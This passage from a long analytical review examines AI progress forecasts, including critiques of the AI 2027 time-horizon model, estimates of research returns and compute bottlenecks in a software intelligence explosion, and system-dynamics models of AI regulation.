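| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 800 years | 5 weeks |
| 4.6 | infinite | 4 months |

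Over the five years before the start, the curves differ by at most about 15%. Two years after it, they still differ by less than a factor of four, which is about the width of METR's usual confidence interval for a single model. By 2030, one curve gives an infinite horizon and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

He then drew six curves, each based on a plausible argument about which data to trust and what happens next. The dates show when each curve reaches the two forecasters' targets.

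| Curve | Reasoning | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster superexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time; ignore the earliest models | Mid 2026 | Mid 2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's medians, with research speed-ups | Mid 2026 | End of 2026 |
| "New normal" | The 2024–2025 exponential continues | Mid 2027 | Mid 2029 |
| Quadexp | Simplest three-parameter curve through all the data | Mid 2029 | Mid 2031 |
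| METR's long-run trend | The 2019–2025 exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| "Last gasp" | Recent gains run out and the horizon levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these and did not consider them equally likely. He set the 10-hour ceiling arbitrarily, since data from the steep part of an S-shaped curve say little about where it will flatten. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog. But their model gave 40 to 45% of its probability to one particular superexponential curve, and nothing in the 11 points justifies choosing that curve over quadexp.

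More data have not shown which curve is right. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* repeats the exercise on METR's 2026 data, using a method from educational testing that estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty. It fits four curves to the growth of ability: a straight line, which makes the horizon grow exponentially, a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off at a ceiling. All four fit about equally well. The first three reach a one-month horizon, at 50% success, between November 2027 and September 2028. Their central dates for a 125-year horizon are December 2029 for the quadratic, June 2030 for the power law and July 2032 for the straight line. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches one month.

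The analyst also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity. In a Bayesian fit like this one, the analyst supplies a range of plausible dates for the singularity, and the data then narrow or shift it. Here the data hardly changed the range, so they contained almost no information about when a singularity would occur, if there is one. The data do count against growth slower than exponential, which the power-law fit excluded.

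A commenter from METR objected that most of these curves would fit badly if the analysis included data back to 2019. The analyst refitted them to all the data and they still scored about equally, although the older models create a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fits well. The date ranges are also too narrow, as the analyst admits, because the method treats METR's estimates of human task times as exact.

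Comparisons like these are only valid if every curve is scored in the same way. *hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits metr* reported that a hyperbola, which has a singularity, fitted METR's horizons better than an exponential. But it measured the hyperbola's errors on a linear scale and the exponential's errors on a logarithmic scale. When a reader applied the same procedure to both, the exponential had the smaller error, 0.107 against 0.141 for the hyperbola, and the original poster accepted the correction.

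### Running the research speed-up backwards

Every run of the AI 2027 model includes a speed-up from AI helping with AI research, so even the "exponential" runs are not exponential in calendar time. After titotal objected to the label, the forecasters added a note that the label refers to growth before this speed-up is applied.

The speed-up is a multiplier on the pace of algorithmic progress. In the code it starts at about 1.1 and rises to Lifland's median of 8.5, or Jurkovic's 5.5, when the superhuman coder arrives. It rises by a constant percentage for each unit of progress. titotal ran this formula backwards and found it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated in the write-up that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%.

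The shape of the formula caused this. For earlier years, it gave a multiplier below 1, which would mean AI tools had once slowed research down. titotal calculated that the formula could give a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if its final value were 1.17, which would nearly remove the speed-up.

The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the constant percentage growth only to the part of the multiplier above 1, so that a 10% speed-up becomes 20%, then 40%, and so on. With the same start and end points, the multiplier halfway through is 3.06 in the published code and 1.87 in the intended version. Fixing this one line made the median date nine months later. Both versions have the same parameters, so checking the parameter values would not have caught the mistake.

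The corrected formula can't give a value below 1. Its results also roughly matched six people's estimates of how much earlier AI systems had sped up research, which the forecasters collected before looking at the results. With the fix, the superexponential horizon curve now fitted METR's past horizons well when run backwards, but the exponential curve fitted the earliest models worse than before. The forecasters called the good fit largely luck because they had not tested it before publication, and they admitted that testing it would have exposed the bug.

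The forecasters also argued that a model shouldn't have to match the past very closely, because the horizon data are few and noisy and combine three sets of tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the horizon curves, since a trend can change, but a weaker defence of the speed-up formula, which contradicted the forecasters' own beliefs about the past.

### A fit that did not enter the code

Lifland gave more weight to the second model, which starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering. That model forecasts when AI will reach a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, and then adds time for AI to gain the abilities it still lacks, such as working in very large codebases or without automatic feedback.

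To estimate when AI would reach a score of 1.5, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, with a ceiling they set at about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had already nearly flattened. He didn't believe that result and took it as a sign that the data were not enough to determine the ceiling. The forecasters had reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year, but every ceiling they tried was above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. They replied that known solutions already score 1.0 and that higher scores look achievable, so a judged ceiling makes more sense than a fitted one near 0.5. That is a good reason to reject the fitted ceiling, but it also means that the forecast date depends on their judgement.

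The simulation used a range of dates that each forecaster entered instead of the fitted curve, which implied 2026. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

titotal first wrote that the write-up had left this input out, and called that a falsehood. The ranges were in fact in one of its tables, and he withdrew the charge and apologised. He still thought that the write-up gave the impression that the curve fed the model. The forecasters agreed that it wasn't fully clear and added that their dates were "informed by but not only derived from" the fit. They also pointed out that the two forecasters had published different dates, which a single fit could not have produced. In an inventory, this input belongs under judgement, however much benchmark data appears next to it.

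### The case for superexponential growth

Because the data help so little, the choice of curve has to rest on arguments. After titotal's critique, the forecasters dropped their argument that the true trend is more superexponential because companies now release models sooner after finishing them. titotal showed that this implies the opposite, because if older models were finished long before their release, progress since then took longer than the release dates suggest. Both sides also came to treat the recent speed-up in METR's data as weak evidence, because it could equally be a temporary jump or a switch to a faster exponential.

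Two conceptual arguments remain. The first starts from the definition of a time horizon, which compares AI with people. Suppose an AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length. Its success rate might fall as tasks get longer, but if it never drops below 80%, the AI's 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's original paper makes this argument. The AI Futures Project repeated it in December 2025, and a reader objected that a superhuman AI only needs a horizon longer than any task one person could finish in a lifetime.

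The definition makes the forecasters' position stronger than it first sounds. They require the AI to work as fast as a person, so it gets more time on longer tasks. They also imagine human coders running at 100 times normal speed, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the coders can recognise a success, they would complete the task about 87% of the time. A fast enough AI could therefore have an infinite horizon without being able to solve every conceivable problem.

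The second argument is that very short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, while long projects depend on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, skills that people reuse at every level of a project. An AI that improves at these skills should improve at many long tasks at once, so doubling task length from 1,000 to 2,000 years should take less progress than doubling it from 1 minute to 2. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar case from newer systems, arguing that an AI that can keep noticing and fixing its own errors has no natural limit on task length, and that progress on large, easily checked software tasks is already superexponential.

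On the other side, titotal thought that longer tasks might be harder for AI than the forecasters allowed, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects to train on. He also asked what could cause the growth at the far end of the curve, where the forecasters' median values take the horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff barely change in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately.

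These arguments make some superexponential growth plausible, especially at long horizons. They don't show that it began in April 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, although it considers this unlikely. Lifland later estimated how hard various doublings would be, without knowing what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of hours with weeks implied a reduction of about 7% in the time per doubling, and his comparison of weeks with years implied about 30%. By his intuitions, the curve was too steep at short horizons and too shallow at long ones. The group kept it because it found no better curve that was as simple. Its replacement for this model, the AI Futures Model, uses the same curve with a median reduction of 8%.

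### What changed, and why the forecasters kept their conclusion

Lifland had revised the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, mostly at the suggestion of another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change was structural. The model now used Davidson's rule for diminishing returns to software research, which moved the median by 13 months.

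Changing when superexponential growth could begin accounted for another five months. In the new version, the switch to superexponential growth became more likely as the horizon grew, instead of being fixed at the start of each run. This fits the argument about long-horizon skills better, but titotal found the delayed start even harder to justify, because the recent speed-up in METR's data could no longer be used to support it. Adding uncertainty about the 10% moved the median by only a month.

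With all the corrections from both critics, the median became November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 and added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

It also apologised for a widely shared graph that seemed to show the model's forecast. The curve didn't come from the model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the model used 10%, and because of a bug, the curve didn't match the caption either. The group maintained that the error had understated its case when new AI systems came out, because the model's central run had lower horizons for 2025 than the graph did.

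The forecasters stood by their conclusion for several reasons. They thought a 30% chance by the end of 2027 was still high enough to plan for. They argued that people can't avoid relying on some view of AI timelines, since someone who ignores the question when deciding whether to go to law school in effect assumes that advanced AI is far off. They also thought that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone, and that publishing the model let other people find its mistakes. They had never claimed that it was as reliable as a physics model. After working through the arguments again, they thought they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%.

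titotal's standard was stricter. He wanted a model to have either strong theoretical support or a good match with past data before anyone made important decisions based on it, and he thought this one had neither. He recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agreed with that advice, but said that such plans have to cover the possibility that AI arrives very soon.

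Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the exchange in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He called the critique excellent in substance but thought it held the forecast to the standards of physics. He agreed that the model needed more uncertainty in nearly every parameter and that the nanosecond result showed something was wrong. To fix this, he suggested keeping the superexponential effect switched off until horizons reach at least a few minutes.

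He was less worried about the poor match with past data, because he saw the superexponential curve as describing future growth. This defence fits the May version better than the April one, in which the doublings of a superexponential run started getting shorter immediately.

Mowshowitz concluded that the criticisms did not challenge the fundamental findings, "only the price", by which he meant the dates and probabilities. He added that these are what a forecast is about, and that 2028 is very different from 2029. He expected slower progress than the forecasters did. He would have relied mainly on the simpler model, treated the size and starting date of the superexponential effect as uncertain, and looked harder at whether that effect and the research speed-up belong in the same model.

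## Testing the thresholds behind a software intelligence explosion

Lifland and Jurkovic build acceleration into their model as an assumption. Other takeoff models derive it from a feedback loop in which AI does research that improves AI software, and the better software does research faster. If this loop can keep speeding up progress without more computing hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. In the simplest of these models, the outcome depends on whether one number is above or below 1.

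### Deriving the threshold

Suppose, as in Kwa's simplified model, that software efficiency S grows according to

S′ = R · S^(1 − β),

where R is research effort and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. Now let AI take over all of the research. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises with S. If R is proportional to S^α, dividing both sides by S gives

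S′/S ∝ S^(α − β).

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency. It rises with S if α is larger than β, and falls if α is smaller. The ratio r = α/β, which modellers call the returns to research, therefore has a threshold at 1.

This is the equation from the first section, with b = α − β. If β is 0.5, an r of 1.2 gives that section's curve that became infinite after 14.3 years, and an r of 0.8 gives the one that gradually slowed. A modeller who knows r only to within 20% can't tell which curve to expect.

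Modellers estimate r from the past, when people did the research and R depended on their number, N. If R is proportional to N^α and software efficiency grows at a steady rate, then α times the growth rate of N equals β times the growth rate of S, so r is the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of N. Equivalently, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

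### What the equation takes for granted

The derivation treats α and β as constants however far S rises. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose training an AI takes two steps whose compute requirements add up, and AI is good at improving only the second. Once the second step needs almost no compute, reducing it further hardly changes the total, and the acceleration stops. They call this a growth spurt. Some parts of the process may also be close to a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

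The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to run and some discoveries have to come in order. They add that most of these models increase the number of AI researchers, while most people who imagine an intelligence explosion think of AI getting smarter. The distinction matters because infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little.

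Full automation is the easiest assumption to relax. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI lets AI take over a growing share of research tasks without ever reaching 100%. An explosion in his model requires two conditions, each with its own version of r that must be above 1. AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, because otherwise each newly automated task only spreads the same computing power across more tasks. The share of tasks left to people also has to shrink quickly, because otherwise those tasks delay all the others.

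### Estimates of r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared ways of measuring r and applied them to five kinds of software. Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish and gave an r of 0.825. They warned that dividing growth rates probably overstates r substantially for chess. The division is exact only if software efficiency grows at a steady rate. The ratio is above α/β if progress is slowing and below it if progress is speeding up.

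Two papers from the research group Forethought argued that an explosion is plausible. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast efficiency doubled in several fields with how fast research inputs grew, and estimated that r was between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from computer vision and used a central value of 1.2 for r. Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they add little independent data.

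Estimates of r also involve judgement. In earlier comments, Davidson described making an adjustment that lowered his median to about 3. He then lowered it further because researchers had been getting new hardware all the time and may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale. They couldn't do that in an explosion on fixed hardware.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers. Tadepalli divided efficiency growth by the growth in staff at leading AI companies. The table lists the results.

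| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | – | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | – | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | – | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | – | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
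| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency and company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The intervals for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals. The others from Erdil and colleagues, and those from Ho and Whitfill, are 90% intervals.

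Only the intervals for logic solvers and language models exclude 1, and both lie above it. Logic solvers are very different from modern AI. The language-model figure is more relevant, but it comes from counting papers on language processing, and Ho and Whitfill point out that language models have also benefited from ideas in other fields, such as computer vision.

They tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. The growth rates of staff and computing power over that period give an r of about 0.96, half the figure from counting papers. This measure has the opposite gap, since it ignores research outside the companies. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r again.

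Tadepalli's r of 1.07 is just as sensitive to choices of this kind. His efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on the falling cost of running AI at a fixed score on a science test. That estimate deserves extra weight because the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. But with equal weights r would be 0.92, and with the cost data alone it would be 1.36.

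Tadepalli's second ratio, for how fast AI takes over tasks, looks more securely above 1, at 3.45. It depends on how research work divides between short and long tasks, which he estimated from the 15 tasks in METR's set with measured times above four hours. Including every task above one hour would have lowered the ratio to about 1.4. When he drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise estimate.

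Cunningham and colleagues took a different approach to the threshold, setting r to 1 on the grounds that software efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. They measured AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that each extra point has to make research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

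Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of about 16 points. That is a gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though they expect the gain per point to rise.

The 15% threshold is sensitive to the assumed growth rate of software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the reported 9% would exceed. Both growth rates are published estimates, and the choice between them reverses the conclusion.

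### What a shortage of computing power does to the threshold

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers to plan them. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays fixed, so research might run short of experiments however many AI researchers there are. Economists usually represent such a shortage with the formula

Y = (0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is the pace of research, K is computing power and L is research labour, including the labour of AI. As in Davidson's 2023 model, ρ sets how badly a scarce input holds up the rest, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is below 0, the two inputs are complements and fixed computing power puts a ceiling on Y. Setting K = 1 and starting from L = 1 gives the following multiples of today's pace.

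| ρ | Labour doubles | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.15 | 1.40 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

When labour doubles, the results for −0.15 and 0 differ by less than 1%, and no data on AI companies are precise enough to detect that difference. With unlimited labour, −0.15 gives a ceiling of about 100, while 0 gives no ceiling. The AI Futures Model has a median of −0.15, and METR's simpler model uses 0.

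The formula also raises the value of r needed for acceleration. If labour rises by 1%, the pace of research rises by only s%, where s = L^ρ / (1 + L^ρ), and progress accelerates only while r·s is above 1. At the start s is 0.5, so an r of 1.2 is no longer enough. With an r of 3, progress accelerates until labour has grown about 100-fold if ρ is −0.15, but stops accelerating before labour has grown sixfold if ρ is −0.4. If ρ is 0, progress accelerates indefinitely.

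Ho and Whitfill worked through the case of ρ = 0, giving computing power a weight of two thirds based on its share of research spending. Labour then has a weight of one third, so r has to exceed 3 for a software intelligence explosion, and none of their central estimates is that high.

### Davidson's case against a tight bottleneck

Researchers at Epoch AI had argued that computing power would stop an explosion early. They had no estimate of ρ for AI research, so they pointed to American manufacturing, where economists have found a value of about −0.4. A value that low would cap the pace of AI research at about six times today's, even with unlimited AI researchers.

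Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only a factor of two, but an explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Their data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, businesses reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ are closer to 0. Davidson suggested that fast-thinking AI could reorganise its research in days or weeks.

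These are good reasons to distrust figures from factories, but they don't show that ρ is close to 0. Davidson made a separate argument for that. He considered what AI researchers could do with abundant labour, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early, and thought it implausible that the pace of progress would max out at less than ten times today's. That rules out any ρ below about −0.3. He settled on a range of −0.2 to 0.

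Davidson judged the maximum speed of research, then chose the ρ that gives that speed. Because his ρ comes from that judgement, a forecast that uses it isn't independent evidence that the maximum is high. He acknowledged that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

Overall, he estimated a 10 to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective computing power by five orders of magnitude within a year, despite the bottleneck.

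### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory figures with figures from AI companies. They collected data on wages, headcounts, the price of computing power and the amount used in training for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

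The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research they want to do. If computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will use more of it per employee, and the method estimates the elasticity of substitution from the size of that response. An elasticity above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, and an elasticity below 1 means they are complements.

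The first version gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that elasticity, computing power would not be a lasting bottleneck, and an explosion would only need r to be above 1.

The second version replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow negative values, so Whitfill and Wu read the result as roughly zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and human researchers could then set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

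Both versions are based on the same trend, in which wages fell as a share of spending. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, so the shift in spending towards it looks like companies substituting it for staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that a single experiment at their scale became more expensive. If the input is counted as experiments at that scale, companies spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

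The data are weak for the input on which the two versions differ. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio would do no harm if it were the same throughout. However, the number of large experiments is research computing divided by training computing, so the assumption holds one of the second version's two inputs constant. They warn that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

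Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This split leans in the opposite direction from the earlier estimate, although the two estimates may cover different things.

In most robustness checks, neither estimate crossed 1. The exception adjusted the price of computing power for better algorithms, which let the same chips do more. This lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below the threshold of 1. In the formula above, it corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which implies a ceiling of around 300 times today's pace.

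Whitfill and Wu did not choose between the versions in the paper. The first uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it did. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later described the findings as inconclusive.

### Which experiments count

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what K stands for. Davidson argues that research needs experiments, and that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If S doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs then grow in proportion to S, and so does Y, whatever the value of ρ. The threshold goes back to r = 1, even if labour and experiments are perfect complements.

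Sceptics reply that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms make these experiments and the largest runs equally more powerful, so the number of large experiments a company can run stays the same. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. He also thinks researchers may be able to learn enough from smaller experiments.

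A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* used the same history to argue against a strongly negative ρ, because the ratio of labour to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson agreed, but thought the argument was weaker against the version with large experiments.

Both arguments rely on a history in which total computing power grew quickly, so neither tests what happens when hardware stops growing. Some evidence suggests that this matters a great deal. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. Without those changes, the 11-year gain falls from nearly 7,000-fold to about 2.6-fold. Using only the 2.6-fold figure, Tadepalli's r would be about 0.1.

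That is too pessimistic for an explosion starting today, because companies would keep the large computers they already have, and the algorithms that need them would still work. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the risk with a simple case in which capability is min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and then have no effect until T grows. An estimate of r from a period when T was growing would not show this limit.

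Experiments could resolve more of the uncertainty about these thresholds than further analysis of old data. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. They also suggest testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They admit that the most informative tests might need as much computing power as a leading company's largest training run.

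Failing the software threshold wouldn't rule out acceleration. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes a "slow" view in which AI has to automate the physical production of chips and everything else it depends on before the feedback loop takes off. Even on that view, the world changes beyond recognition within years.

### How large an explosion could be

If r stays above 1, the equation gives an infinite result, so it can't predict how large an explosion would be. Davidson and Houlden therefore added two inputs: how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The second input strongly affects the size of the explosion, and past measurements of r contain no information about it.

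A critic on LessWrong objected that the paper had far more mathematical detail than its evidence could support. The critic saw no evidence or even informal argument in it about the limits that determine an explosion's size, and worried that readers would take the results too seriously.

Davidson disagreed with the claim that there was no evidence. He thought r might already be below 1 when AI takes over the research, which would keep the explosion short. Ten years' worth of progress would also mean improving efficiency by about ten orders of magnitude, comparable to all the gains engineers have ever made in computing hardware, so r could well fall below 1 along the way. He had some rough calculations and expert guesses about how far software might surpass the human brain.

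He conceded the guesses were particularly untrustworthy and that some of the possible gains could be larger than his upper estimates. He agreed to add warnings to the paper. More generally, he accepted that the evidence doesn't constrain the answer much, and said the same of forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

Davidson still defended running the simulations, because a precise model lets other people change an assumption and see what follows. That is a good reason to publish a model, but the spread of its Monte Carlo results can't be more reliable than the input ranges the modeller chose, and the range for the limit was mostly guesswork.

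## Checking the feedback loops in system-dynamics models

The takeoff models in the last section depend mainly on one feedback loop, in which better AI software speeds up the research that improves it. A system-dynamics model can have dozens of loops, covering politics and public opinion as well as research. The modeller often has little data on any of them, so it makes sense to check the diagram of the loops before the numbers.

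The modeller starts with a guess about which causes produce the behaviour of interest. They draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, with a plus sign if raising the cause raises the effect and a minus sign if raising the cause lowers it. Arrows that lead back to where they started form a loop. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, is reinforcing, which means a change in any of its quantities comes back as a push in the same direction. A loop with an odd number is balancing, and the push comes back in the opposite direction. The modeller then chooses the stocks and writes an equation for each flow.

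A model's loop diagram often determines what kinds of behaviour are possible. A reinforcing loop on its own usually gives exponential growth or decline. A balancing loop moves a stock towards a target, and a long delay in the loop can make the stock overshoot. If a stock grows by using up a resource it needs and nothing replenishes that resource, growth ends in collapse. The numbers in the model affect when the peak comes and how high it is. A teaching paper from MIT (1997) applies one such structure to oil extraction, a herd of deer and the Mayan population.

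A modeller's omissions can matter just as much. The diagram in Moosavihaghighi's *Analyzing the Impacts of AI Development and Adaptation on Human Life* has four reinforcing loops, in which AI raises productivity, improves public services, earns profits for reinvestment and helps governments make economic policy. It also has three balancing loops, in which unemployment, loss of privacy and ethical concerns slow AI through public opposition or regulation. There is no loop for a shortage of chips or data, so AI in this diagram slows down only if people object to it. The model is still a schematic that may change, and Moosavihaghighi calls finding its conceptual boundary the main challenge of the work.

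### A model of pausing AI

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes a more developed model that they built at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. It has three layers. "Reality" contains the technology and its market, "Perception" contains present and future harms, and "Response" contains the politics that turn concern about those harms into regulation. Regulation slows AI development in the "Reality" layer.

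In the main reinforcing loop, more capable AI provides better tools and attracts more investment, which make AI more capable still. Safety research also benefits from better AI, but it has to keep up with systems that are getting harder to control. In the main balancing loop, more capable AI causes harm, which angers the public and leads to regulation that slows progress. Activists speed up this loop and industry lobbying obstructs it.

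The team put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI capability of 1 means "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence), where they say many of the model's assumptions break down. These scales keep the mathematics simple, but nobody can observe a public grievance of 0.4, so nobody can use data to estimate how much regulation it should produce. The team also replaced individual accidents with a smooth incident rate. This makes it hard to represent a single disaster that suddenly changes public opinion, although they think such an overreaction could be important.

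WillPetillo and colleagues say that drawing the causal structure is the useful part of their model, and they treat the simulation's output mainly as a consistency check. If an outcome looks implausible, they reconsider the logic that produced it. This is a good way to find gaps in one's own thinking, and they report that making their assumptions precise made them less certain. But a plausible output is not evidence for the model, because they revised the model when its output looked wrong.

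The team concludes that the path from an AI incident to regulation has many steps, each with losses and delays, and that measures that shorten it, such as transparency laws, may matter more than they seem. The direction of this result follows from the diagram, but its size depends on numbers the team did not test. They name sensitivity analysis as the natural next step and say they lacked the time and tools to do it.

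### The small capacity-and-limiter model

The same team built a much smaller model of a process that feeds on itself and a limiter that tries to catch up with it. They report that capacity grows exponentially, grows in a straight line or levels off, depending on whether one ratio is below, equal to or above 1. The following equations are a reconstruction that reproduces this behaviour, not the team's own code:

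C′ = a(C − L)

L′ = k(C − L)

C is capacity, such as the capability of AI, and L is the strength of the limiter, such as regulation. The rate a sets how fast the gap between them drives further growth, and k sets how fast the gap strengthens the limiter. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap grows at the rate a − k. If the initial gap is G, capacity has risen after t years by

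aG · (e^((a − k)t) − 1) / (a − k).

When k is larger than a, the exponential term decays to zero and capacity levels off at aG/(k − a) above its starting level. The table gives the rise in capacity for a = 0.5 per year, in multiples of the initial gap.

| Years | k = 0.4 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 32 | 10 | 4.3 |
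| 50 | 740 | 25 | 5.0 |

Growth never ends when k = 0.4, but when k = 0.6 it has a ceiling at the starting level plus five times the initial gap. The outcome depends on the ratio k/a, which no one has measured for AI and its regulation. Two years of data would hardly help, because the three runs are still within about 20% of each other at that point.

WillPetillo and colleagues say that every other variable changes only the scale of the graph. That is true of these equations, but only because the limiter reacts immediately, whereas their full model has a delay at every step. Suppose instead that regulators respond to a perceived gap P, which catches up with the real one after an average of five years:

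L′ = kP

P′ = (C − L − P)/5

If regulators start out unaware of the gap, capacity grows without limit at k = 0.6 instead of levelling off. After 20 years it has risen by 440 times the initial gap, instead of 4.3 times. If regulators perceive more than two-thirds of the gap from the start, the limiter still stops growth. One extra delay therefore makes the ratio an unreliable guide, because whether growth stops now also depends on a starting value.

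### The field's own tests

System dynamicists have standard tests for problems like this. In *Formal Aspects of Model Validity and Validation in System Dynamics* (1996), Yaman Barlas argued for testing a model's structure before its behaviour, because a wrong structure can still produce the right output. John Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000) gives a longer list of tests, five of which are especially useful for AI risk models.

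The boundary adequacy test checks whether the model includes the important causes, and whether adding or removing some changes the conclusion. The delay above is an example. For the pausing-AI model, the team included only quantities that belonged to both a feedback loop and a story about limiting AI through governance. Taken literally, that rule excludes a slowdown caused by investors losing interest, and the omission could make regulation look more necessary than it is.

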